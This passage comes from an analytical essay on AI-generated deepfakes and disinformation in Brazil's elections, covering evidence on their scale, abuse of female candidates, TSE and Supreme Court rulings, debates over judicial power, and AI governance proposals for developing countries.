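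These figures make the earlier international counts look very low. *Surge in election-related deepfakes* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Surfshark, a company that sells privacy software, found 235 election deepfake incidents in 46 countries since 2020. Lupa found more than twice as many deepfakes in one country in under six weeks. The two counts are not directly comparable, since one incident may involve many posts. But Surfshark counted only cases that news media had reported, and 87 of its 235 were in the United States, which may partly reflect how closely the press there covers the subject. Such a count misses most of what a dedicated local team can find, and the reassuring totals from 2024 may have had the same weakness.

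The most common use of AI in Brazil's campaign was to invent endorsements of candidates, in deepfakes with millions of views, according to Verificado's *Cómo la inteligencia artificial está influyendo en la desinformación electoral en Brasil* (2026). Panamerican Dispatch's *How Pro-Bolsonaro Deep Fakes Have Fueled Disinformation Amid Brazil's Elections* (2026) describes a fictitious young woman who dances beside the far-right candidate Flávio Bolsonaro at a rally. She appears in several videos, which have also drawn millions of views.

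The two examples deceive in different ways. A false endorsement is a factual claim that the supposed endorser can deny. The dancing woman makes the candidate's supporters look young and attractive, which isn't a claim anyone could check. Advertisers have long done this with hired actors. AI makes it cheaper and lets a campaign or a fan pass it off as a spontaneous moment.

Rulings about deepfakes by Brazil's electoral courts rose 356% in 2026, and the total since 2020 reached 403, according to Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026* (2026). The increase probably reflects more deepfakes, but it also reflects more candidates knowing they can complain about them. Not every ruling confirms a deception. In 2024, for example, a São Paulo court dismissed the complaint about Amaral's Ken video.

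These findings are good evidence for the institute's claims about cost and realism. People made many convincing fakes, and others watched them. The findings reveal little about targeting or deception for hire, because Lupa counted posts and labels, not the clients who paid for the posts or the groups the posts were aimed at. They also don't measure the effect on votes. Someone can watch a fake endorsement and disbelieve it, or believe it and vote as they had already planned. The same problem weakened Muggah and Margolis's claim that fake news helped Bolsonaro in 2022.

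### Are machines running influence operations?

An influence operation is a coordinated, usually concealed effort to change what people believe or do. The most alarming version of the AI argument is that software will soon run such operations with hardly any people. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) reported no clear evidence as of October 2026 that fully autonomous "swarms" were operating at scale.

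They define a swarm narrowly, as many AI agents that keep stable identities, coordinate, divide up the work and adjust to how people respond. Asking a chatbot for fifty angry posts is only producing content with AI's help, and a network of fifty fake accounts run by one person is not a swarm either if the accounts do not adapt.

Schroeder and colleagues expect teams of people and AI to come first. People would supply the strategy, local knowledge and trusted accounts, while AI would supply volume, translation and many variations. They cite one state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI. A survey experiment detected no loss of credibility in the articles. This supports the institute's point about cost, but it doesn't show that readers changed their minds. Experiments also suggest that small, freely available models on ordinary computers can cut the cost of writing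 political messages in an invented person's voice, though researchers have yet to test them in a real campaign.

Their paper is about Africa, where the International Telecommunication Union estimated that 36% of people were online in 2025, so operations of this kind would reach much of the population only second-hand. Brazil lacks that protection because about nine in ten Brazilians use the internet, according to the institute's figures.

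Evidence may also be lacking because researchers can't see all of the activity. *IO Factory* points out that platforms restrict access to their data, and that important signals may become clear only after a campaign has ended. This is a fair warning, but if every low count is treated as a sign of how well the operators have hidden, no finding could ever count against the alarm about AI.

### Was the fear exaggerated?

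The institute's warning largely went beyond the evidence for 2023 and 2024. It wrote that the potential reach of deception "looks limitless" when its only source on the subject was a five-year-old forecast, and the next round of elections produced jokes, scams and a small number of serious fakes. By 2026, deepfakes had become common enough that *Deepfakes Are Dominating Global Elections, and Regulation Is Playing Catch-Up* (Badgi, 2026) treats them as a routine problem for governments. The institute's prediction about the supply of fakes was early and basically right, but the damage it predicted to elections has still not been measured.

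Low counts are still a poor guide to some of the harm because they leave out most of what people forward on WhatsApp. Audio makes this worse, since Becker Castellaro and colleagues found it prominent among the deceptive cases of 2024 and consider it the format most likely to defeat verification. A fake voice recording passed among relatives could reach many people without being counted. How often this happens is unknown, which is more a reason for wide uncertainty than for assuming the worst.

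Abuse of women is better documented. In Brazil's 2024 elections, deepfakes placed female candidates in explicit or compromising scenes. In Mexico, someone circulated an image of Senator Andrea Chávez's face on another person's half-naked body. Men were targets too, but usually over their political statements, while the attacks on women were sexual. Even if the images change no votes, a candidate loses campaign time reporting them and getting them removed, and other women may decide not to run. The institute's 2023 bulletin named women among the favourite targets of online abuse, but its passage on AI did not mention sexual deepfakes, so it missed one of the clearest ways AI was about to hurt people in politics.

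Trust is the hardest part to assess, because AI can damage it even when nobody has made a fake. In the 2024 runoff for mayor of Fortaleza, a recording circulated in which the candidate André Fernandes seemed to endorse bribery and vote buying. He said it was an AI forgery and accused his opponent's team of making it. Fact-checkers consulted experts, who could not tell whether it was fake. Someone may have used AI to smear him, or the recording may have been genuine and the existence of AI gave him an excuse, an effect that legal scholars call the "liar's dividend". Voters had no way to know which, and a count of confirmed deepfakes would not include the case.

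Too much trust in AI can also cause problems. In 2025 Bolsonaro urged citizens to ask AI tools about Alexandre de Moraes's conduct in the case that accused him of plotting a coup. He was presenting chatbots as neutral, although their answers can depend heavily on how users word the question. Becker Castellaro and colleagues had not seen this use before, and it doesn't fit any of the institute's four points, since nobody needs to forge anything. But these are single episodes. Brazilians' trust in government was already very low in 2022, and no survey has yet separated AI's effect on it from other causes.

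## What does he propose, and what are the objections?

Muggah and the Igarapé Institute propose four main remedies: teaching voters about disinformation and warning them early, formal agreements with platforms and parties, legal duties for platforms, and a larger say for developing countries in AI rules. Muggah is a named author of an article supporting the agreements and legal duties, and of a brief on AI governance. The case for teaching voters about disinformation comes mainly from institute texts that do not list him as an author.

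Brazil has since taken steps that resemble most of these proposals, although there is no evidence that Muggah caused any of them. Judges made most of the binding rules, while Congress left the main bill on platforms unfinished. The judges' role matters because the most serious objection to Brazil's approach is that it gives them too much power over speech.

### Teaching voters and warning them early

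In the *Disinformation Pulse* report, Taboada and colleagues called digital education and verifiable information "the most reliable antidote" to disinformation. They wanted authorities to act before a false story spreads, because such stories tend to persist once people have heard them. For example, a voter who already knows that every voting machine prints its own totals may be harder to fool with a rumour about altered results.

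The institute presented several of the TSE's services as lessons for other countries. One is Fact or Rumor, a page of fact-checks that the court opened in January 2020. People can read it on their phones without paying for data. The court also launched a WhatsApp chatbot that answers questions about voting and helps people check claims, and ran a campaign called "If it's fake news, don't share it".

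Fact or Rumor had almost 13 million views in 2020, fewer than one for every ten voters. The campaign's reach is harder to judge. Taboada and colleagues wrote that it reached about 130 million Brazilians, but the Igarapé Institute gave the same number as page views in its November 2023 bulletin, and one person can generate many page views.

The people who most need these services may be the least likely to believe them, because the court that runs them is the one accused in the rumours. By January 2023, the court had offered the services for two elections, yet nearly 40% of Brazilians told pollsters that Bolsonaro had really won. The share might have been higher without the services, but the institute did not compare voters who used them with voters who didn't.

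### Agreements with platforms, parties and fact-checkers

Court orders usually deal with particular posts or accounts. A platform can change how its whole service works, but it may not know which claims about Brazilian voting are false. The agreements are meant to combine the court's knowledge with the platforms' control. In August 2022 the TSE opened an alert system through which it flagged misleading posts to platforms and could refer serious cases to electoral prosecutors. By then the court had more than 150 partners, including Google, Meta's networks, TikTok, political parties and fact-checking agencies.

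Some partners made real changes. WhatsApp limited message sharing and opened a channel for complaints about mass mailings. YouTube banned baseless claims that the voting machines were hacked in 2018, and cut off advertising income for the web channel of the right-wing broadcaster Jovem Pan after repeated violations.

The agreements are voluntary, which Muggah saw as a weakness from the start. He, Hurel and Francisco called them promising but "just the beginning" in a 2020 article for Americas Quarterly. WhatsApp had already restricted bulk messages, and extreme-right content was moving to Telegram, which had not signed. The three writers concluded that governments would need rules to reward companies that cooperate and punish those that refuse.

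Taboada and colleagues judged the government and civic efforts of 2022 to be "somewhat effective". They based this judgment on a description of what the courts, platforms and civic groups did, on figures for reach and removals, and on the fact that Brazil's democracy survived the election. They did not measure whether fewer people saw or believed false claims as a result. They acknowledged that attacks on the electoral system spread faster than officials could contain them, often because users reposted deleted posts on other networks.

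The institute was also judging work it had taken part in. It belonged to the TSE's Observatory of Transparency in Elections, a group of civil society organisations that Taboada and colleagues wrote had helped to strengthen the court. They disclosed the institute's membership, but an outside evaluator would have been more convincing.

The court has continued to work this way, taking two steps in August 2026 that fit the institute's preference for formal cooperation. The TSE (2026) announced a council of specialists from ten fields to advise its president on disinformation and AI. It also signed an agreement on good practice in the use of AI with the Attorney General's Office, which represents the federal government in court.

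### Do platforms neglect Portuguese?

The institute bases its argument for stronger rules on incentives. Moderation costs money, and platforms spend most on it where regulators and lawsuits can cost them more, which the institute believes is the English-speaking world. Automated tools also detect toxic language better in English, so Brazilian users get weaker protection from both software and staff. If this is right, voluntary promises will not be enough, because companies face little penalty for neglecting Portuguese.

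The institute's main example is the 2022 Global Witness test, in which Meta first approved all ten false election advertisements and later approved four of the same ten. One of the ten falsely accused the TSE of rigging the vote by tampering with the voting machines, although Meta was a partner in the court's programme at the time.

The test shows that Meta's checks were failing in Brazil, but not that they were worse than its checks in English. Showing that would require submitting equivalent advertisements in Portuguese and English. The improvement from ten to four is also hard to interpret, since Meta may have improved its checks in general or only recognised advertisements it had seen before.

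### Should platforms answer for what users post?

A law could change these incentives by penalizing neglect. Platforms objected that they cannot realistically judge the truth of everything users post, and that Article 19 of the Marco Civil protected them unless they disobeyed a court order. The article also protects users, because a company that can be penalized for leaving a post up but not for taking it down has a reason to delete lawful posts whenever it is unsure.

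The main attempt at a statute was bill 2630, known as the "fake news" bill. Global Americans' *Brazil, democracy, and the "fake news" bill* (2021) describes it as an effort to make social media and private messaging more transparent, with risks for free speech. The Senate passed it in 2020. The lower house postponed its vote in May 2023, and in April 2024 the speaker, Arthur Lira, shelved the text and promised a working group to write a new one. In March 2026, Michelotti and Dourado wrote that Brazil still had no permanent framework for large technology companies.

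The Supreme Court acted first, ruling in June 2025 by eight votes to three that Article 19 was partly unconstitutional. A platform can now be liable if it ignores a user's notice about illegal content, even without a court order. The judges presume that the platform is responsible for paid advertisements and posts spread by bot networks. Platforms must also act without notice against certain grave offences, including attacks on democracy, but they are liable only for systemic failure, not for a single missed post. Defamation claims still require a court order, and the old rule still covers private messages.

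The ruling brings the law closer to the rules Muggah and his co-authors called for in 2020, which would punish companies for refusing to cooperate. It goes against the interests of Google and Meta, which he has advised. An advertisement like those in the Global Witness test could now cost Meta money. But judges made the rule, and they asked Congress to legislate and left the special rules for elections to electoral law and the TSE.

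Even with a statute, someone would have to define disinformation. On his first day in office in January 2023, Lula created a legal office to defend democracy and counter disinformation about government policy. The Attorney General's Office had drafted a definition that covered intentional lying meant to harm "public policy". In "Brazil breaks new ground in the global fight against fake news", which openDemocracy published that month, Muggah and Margolis called the definition "as sweeping as it is imprecise", since a government could apply it to its opponents. The institute later cited laws in Venezuela and Nicaragua as examples of this danger.

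### The dispute over Alexandre de Moraes

Moraes acted without waiting for Congress. According to the institute's 2023 bulletin, he ordered platforms to remove hundreds of posts, threatened to shut down Telegram in Brazil and banned several influencers from social media. He sent federal police to the homes of business executives who had written favourably about a coup in a private WhatsApp group. He also had a member of Congress arrested over a video attacking the Supreme Court.

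Some of these measures are easier than others to defend as protection against disinformation. A false claim that the machines change votes can mislead voters about a fact. The executives' private messages expressed a political preference. They might have been evidence of a plot, but they did not deceive the public. Taboada and colleagues reported that in October 2022 the TSE also restricted some material because it was thought to spread disinformation or give one campaign an unfair advantage, even though it was not "blatantly fake."

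Bolsonaro's supporters and some libertarians called this censorship. Digital rights activists worried more narrowly about who decides when an opinion becomes incitement. Muggah and Margolis quoted Claudio Lucena, a legal scholar who sits on Brazil's data protection council. Lucena compared Moraes's power to that of Sergio Moro, the judge in the "Car Wash" corruption cases, who was later disgraced for exceeding his authority.

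Moraes's defenders replied that most of his fellow justices had upheld his decisions and that other institutions had failed to act. The justices' support is only partly reassuring, because no higher Brazilian court can correct the Supreme Court if its majority is wrong. The other institutions' failure explains why the court acted but does not show that each order was proportionate.

The conflict grew in 2024, when Elon Musk, the owner of X (formerly Twitter), refused Moraes's order to block accounts that openDemocracy (2025) describes as spreading disinformation and threats against authorities. Musk called Moraes a dictator and closed X's Brazilian offices, and the platform was then offline in Brazil for more than a month. Brazil showed it could punish a company for defying its courts, but the shutdown also cut off millions of users who were not accused of any wrongdoing.

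Muggah and Margolis took a position between the two sides in early 2023. In January they wrote that the Supreme Court's quick removal of false posts in 2022 "certainly provides a template for other countries". They blamed Congress for encouraging "judicial overreach" by taking its lost votes to the court. A few days later, in their article for Context, they credited Moraes with "leaning in where other national institutions have ducked", but warned that the government must keep "oversight from becoming overreach". They thought neither laissez-faire nor censorship would work.

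That second warning was addressed to Lula's government, not to Moraes. They did not name an order by Moraes in either article that they thought went too far, so it is hard to know where they would draw the line. Taboada and colleagues came closer to criticizing the courts, writing that judges acting without specific legislation on disinformation could be "an invitation to arbitrariness". In 2014 Muggah himself warned against treating a digital threat as a matter of survival that justifies exceptional powers. He did not apply that argument to the judges in 2023, although it fits them well.

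### Brazil's rules for AI in campaigns

Brazil quickly made binding rules on campaign AI, again through its electoral court, the TSE. In 2024, under Moraes, the court required campaigns to disclose AI in their advertisements and banned deepfakes, with disqualification as a possible penalty, according to The Brazilian Report. The institute had called for stronger oversight of online content a few months earlier but had not proposed these rules.

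The court went further for 2026. Mann (2026), in *Brazil's Electoral Court Tightens Internet and AI Rules for 2026 Vote*, lists the deepfake ban, mandatory labels, new duties for platforms and a blackout before the vote. Michelotti and Dourado say the blackout runs from 72 hours before the election until 24 hours after it and bans AI-made content featuring candidates or public figures. AI services may not recommend candidates or tell people how to vote. Platforms can be liable if they fail to remove unlabelled or otherwise unlawful AI content.

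A blackout makes some sense because a fake released the night before a vote leaves no time for a denial. But it bans harmless or openly labelled AI content, and it does little about small foreign companies with no office in Brazil. Michelotti and Dourado point out that such firms often supply the tools for making fake nude images. They also doubt that a few judges with limited technical expertise should be the country's main AI regulators. A general AI bill was stalled in the lower house when they wrote.

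The most important test of the deepfake ban came from Flávio Bolsonaro's campaign. At his party's convention in July 2026, an AI-generated video showed his father, who was in prison for leading a coup attempt, urging people to support Flávio's candidacy. Lula's party and its allies asked the TSE to act. On 1 September the judges refused by four votes to three, treating the video as part of a private event held before his candidacy was official, as Savarese (2026) reported in *Brazil's electoral court sets new standards for AI deepfakes*.

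The judges also defined a deepfake as content that looks realistic enough to pass for a genuine recording and is intended to create, reproduce or alter a person's image, voice or statements. Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026) reports that the person may be living, dead or fictitious, so the definition could cover an invented supporter as well as a real politician. The judges voted five to two to limit the ban to electoral advertising.

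This gave campaigns a clearer rule, but a party can still show a realistic fake at its own event, and supporters can then share clips of it online. The court held that streaming a convention does not automatically turn an endorsement made there into early campaigning. Ribeiro (2026) noted in *Brazil's electoral court defines deepfakes. And lets one go* that the video was the most talked-about deepfake of the campaign. More than 50 other cases could depend on the decision, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes* (2026).

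Floriano de Azevedo Marques was one of the three dissenting judges. In June he had argued for preventive measures against deepfakes, as Coutinho (2026) reported in *TSE aposta em cooperação com plataformas e restrições a conteúdo sintético*. Nunes Marques, the court's president, wrote the winning opinion.

Nunes Marques was less lenient close to the runoff. On 21 October he suspended posts with artificial content after Lula's campaign complained about 32 profiles, according to Agência Brasil's *Nunes Marques suspende postagens ilegais contra campanha de Lula* (2026). The court then barred the right-wing congressman Nikolas Ferreira and the influencer Pablo Marçal from publishing false posts until the vote. Morales (2026), in *Brazil Court Bars False Posts Before Vote*, reported a fine of US$20,000 per post.

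The order against Ferreira and Marçal covered posts they had not yet written, so they had to guess what the court would consider false. When the court imposed it, its president was a Bolsonaro appointee to the Supreme Court, which suggests that the problem of judicial power extends beyond Moraes. Yet compliance with the AI rules remained poor, and enforcement was weak against people who were less famous. More than half of the AI posts that Lupa had found by the eve of the runoff had no label.

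### A larger say for developing countries

Muggah's proposals on AI governance are mostly about who writes the rules. Their evidence comes from a survey of AI laws, policies and standards in the Igarapé Institute's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Efforts in the Global South* (2024). New America's website credits this text to Muggah and Seiler (2024), but the text's first endnote lists the researcher Giulia Neaher as the writer and Muggah as one of four contributors.

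The researchers found 473 documents from 2011 to 2023. Europe produced 207 of them, Latin America 26 and Africa 11. Only ten were binding, and many of the rest were recommendations or government programmes. The Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* updated the survey in June 2025.

| | January 2024 survey | June 2025 update |
|---|---|---|
| All documents | 473 | 734 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 26 | 45 |
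| Issued in 2022 | 24 | 101 |
| Issued in 2023 | 15 | 98 |
| Binding laws or agreements | 10 | 24 |

The first survey evidently missed most of the recent documents. It showed rule-making declining just as ChatGPT appeared, but the update shows nearly a hundred new documents a year. The main finding holds up better, since Latin America's share stayed at about 6%.

The institute also reports that the share of documents from the Global South rose from 20% in 2017 to 38% in 2024. Its definition of the Global South includes China and Singapore, which both have influence over AI and together account for 51 of the group's 183 documents. Counting documents is also a crude measure of power, because one European law that companies must obey can matter more than dozens of recommendations.

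Muggah, LaForge and Seiler used the first survey in a brief to the G20, the group of major economies that Brazil chaired in 2024. They asked the G20 to negotiate a statement of AI goals that reflects developing countries' priorities, bring digital ministers together to build shared policies, and create a forum where countries could pool data and computing power. T20 Brasil, a network of think tanks that advises the G20, published the brief, and New America's *Bridging the AI Governance Divide* (2024) announced it in August.

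The brief argues that rules written in rich countries can do harm elsewhere. In Kenya, for example, lawmakers proposed that companies buy a costly licence before releasing an AI model. Large American firms, which could afford one, had promoted the same idea at home, but Kenyan start-ups protested that it would shut them out. For developing countries, the brief says, "misuse of AI may be less of a risk than missed use", where "missed use" means losing AI's benefits in health, education and farming.

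This is in tension with Muggah's warnings about elections, because the brief lists disinformation among the misuses that rich countries concentrate on. A government could reasonably worry about both, but a poor country with few officials has to choose what to regulate first, and the brief gives it a reason to make election deepfakes a lower priority.

Politics is another obstacle. Muggah and his co-authors rejected a single global AI agency as "politically impossible" and preferred a patchwork of institutions. In February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign even a non-binding statement at the Paris AI summit. *From Global Governance to Nationalism* puts the two countries' combined share of world AI funding at about 40%.

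Brazil made AI governance and information integrity priorities of its G20 presidency, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #71 Advancing Rights-Respecting AI Governance and Digital Inclusion*. These priorities match the brief's concerns, but Brazil had its own reasons for choosing them. Direct exchanges between developing countries may be easier to arrange. In July 2026, for example, the TSE presented its work on deepfakes at a forum run by India's election commission. Smaller countries could copy Brazil's rules from such meetings, but they may find them harder to enforce because a platform has less to lose by leaving a small market.
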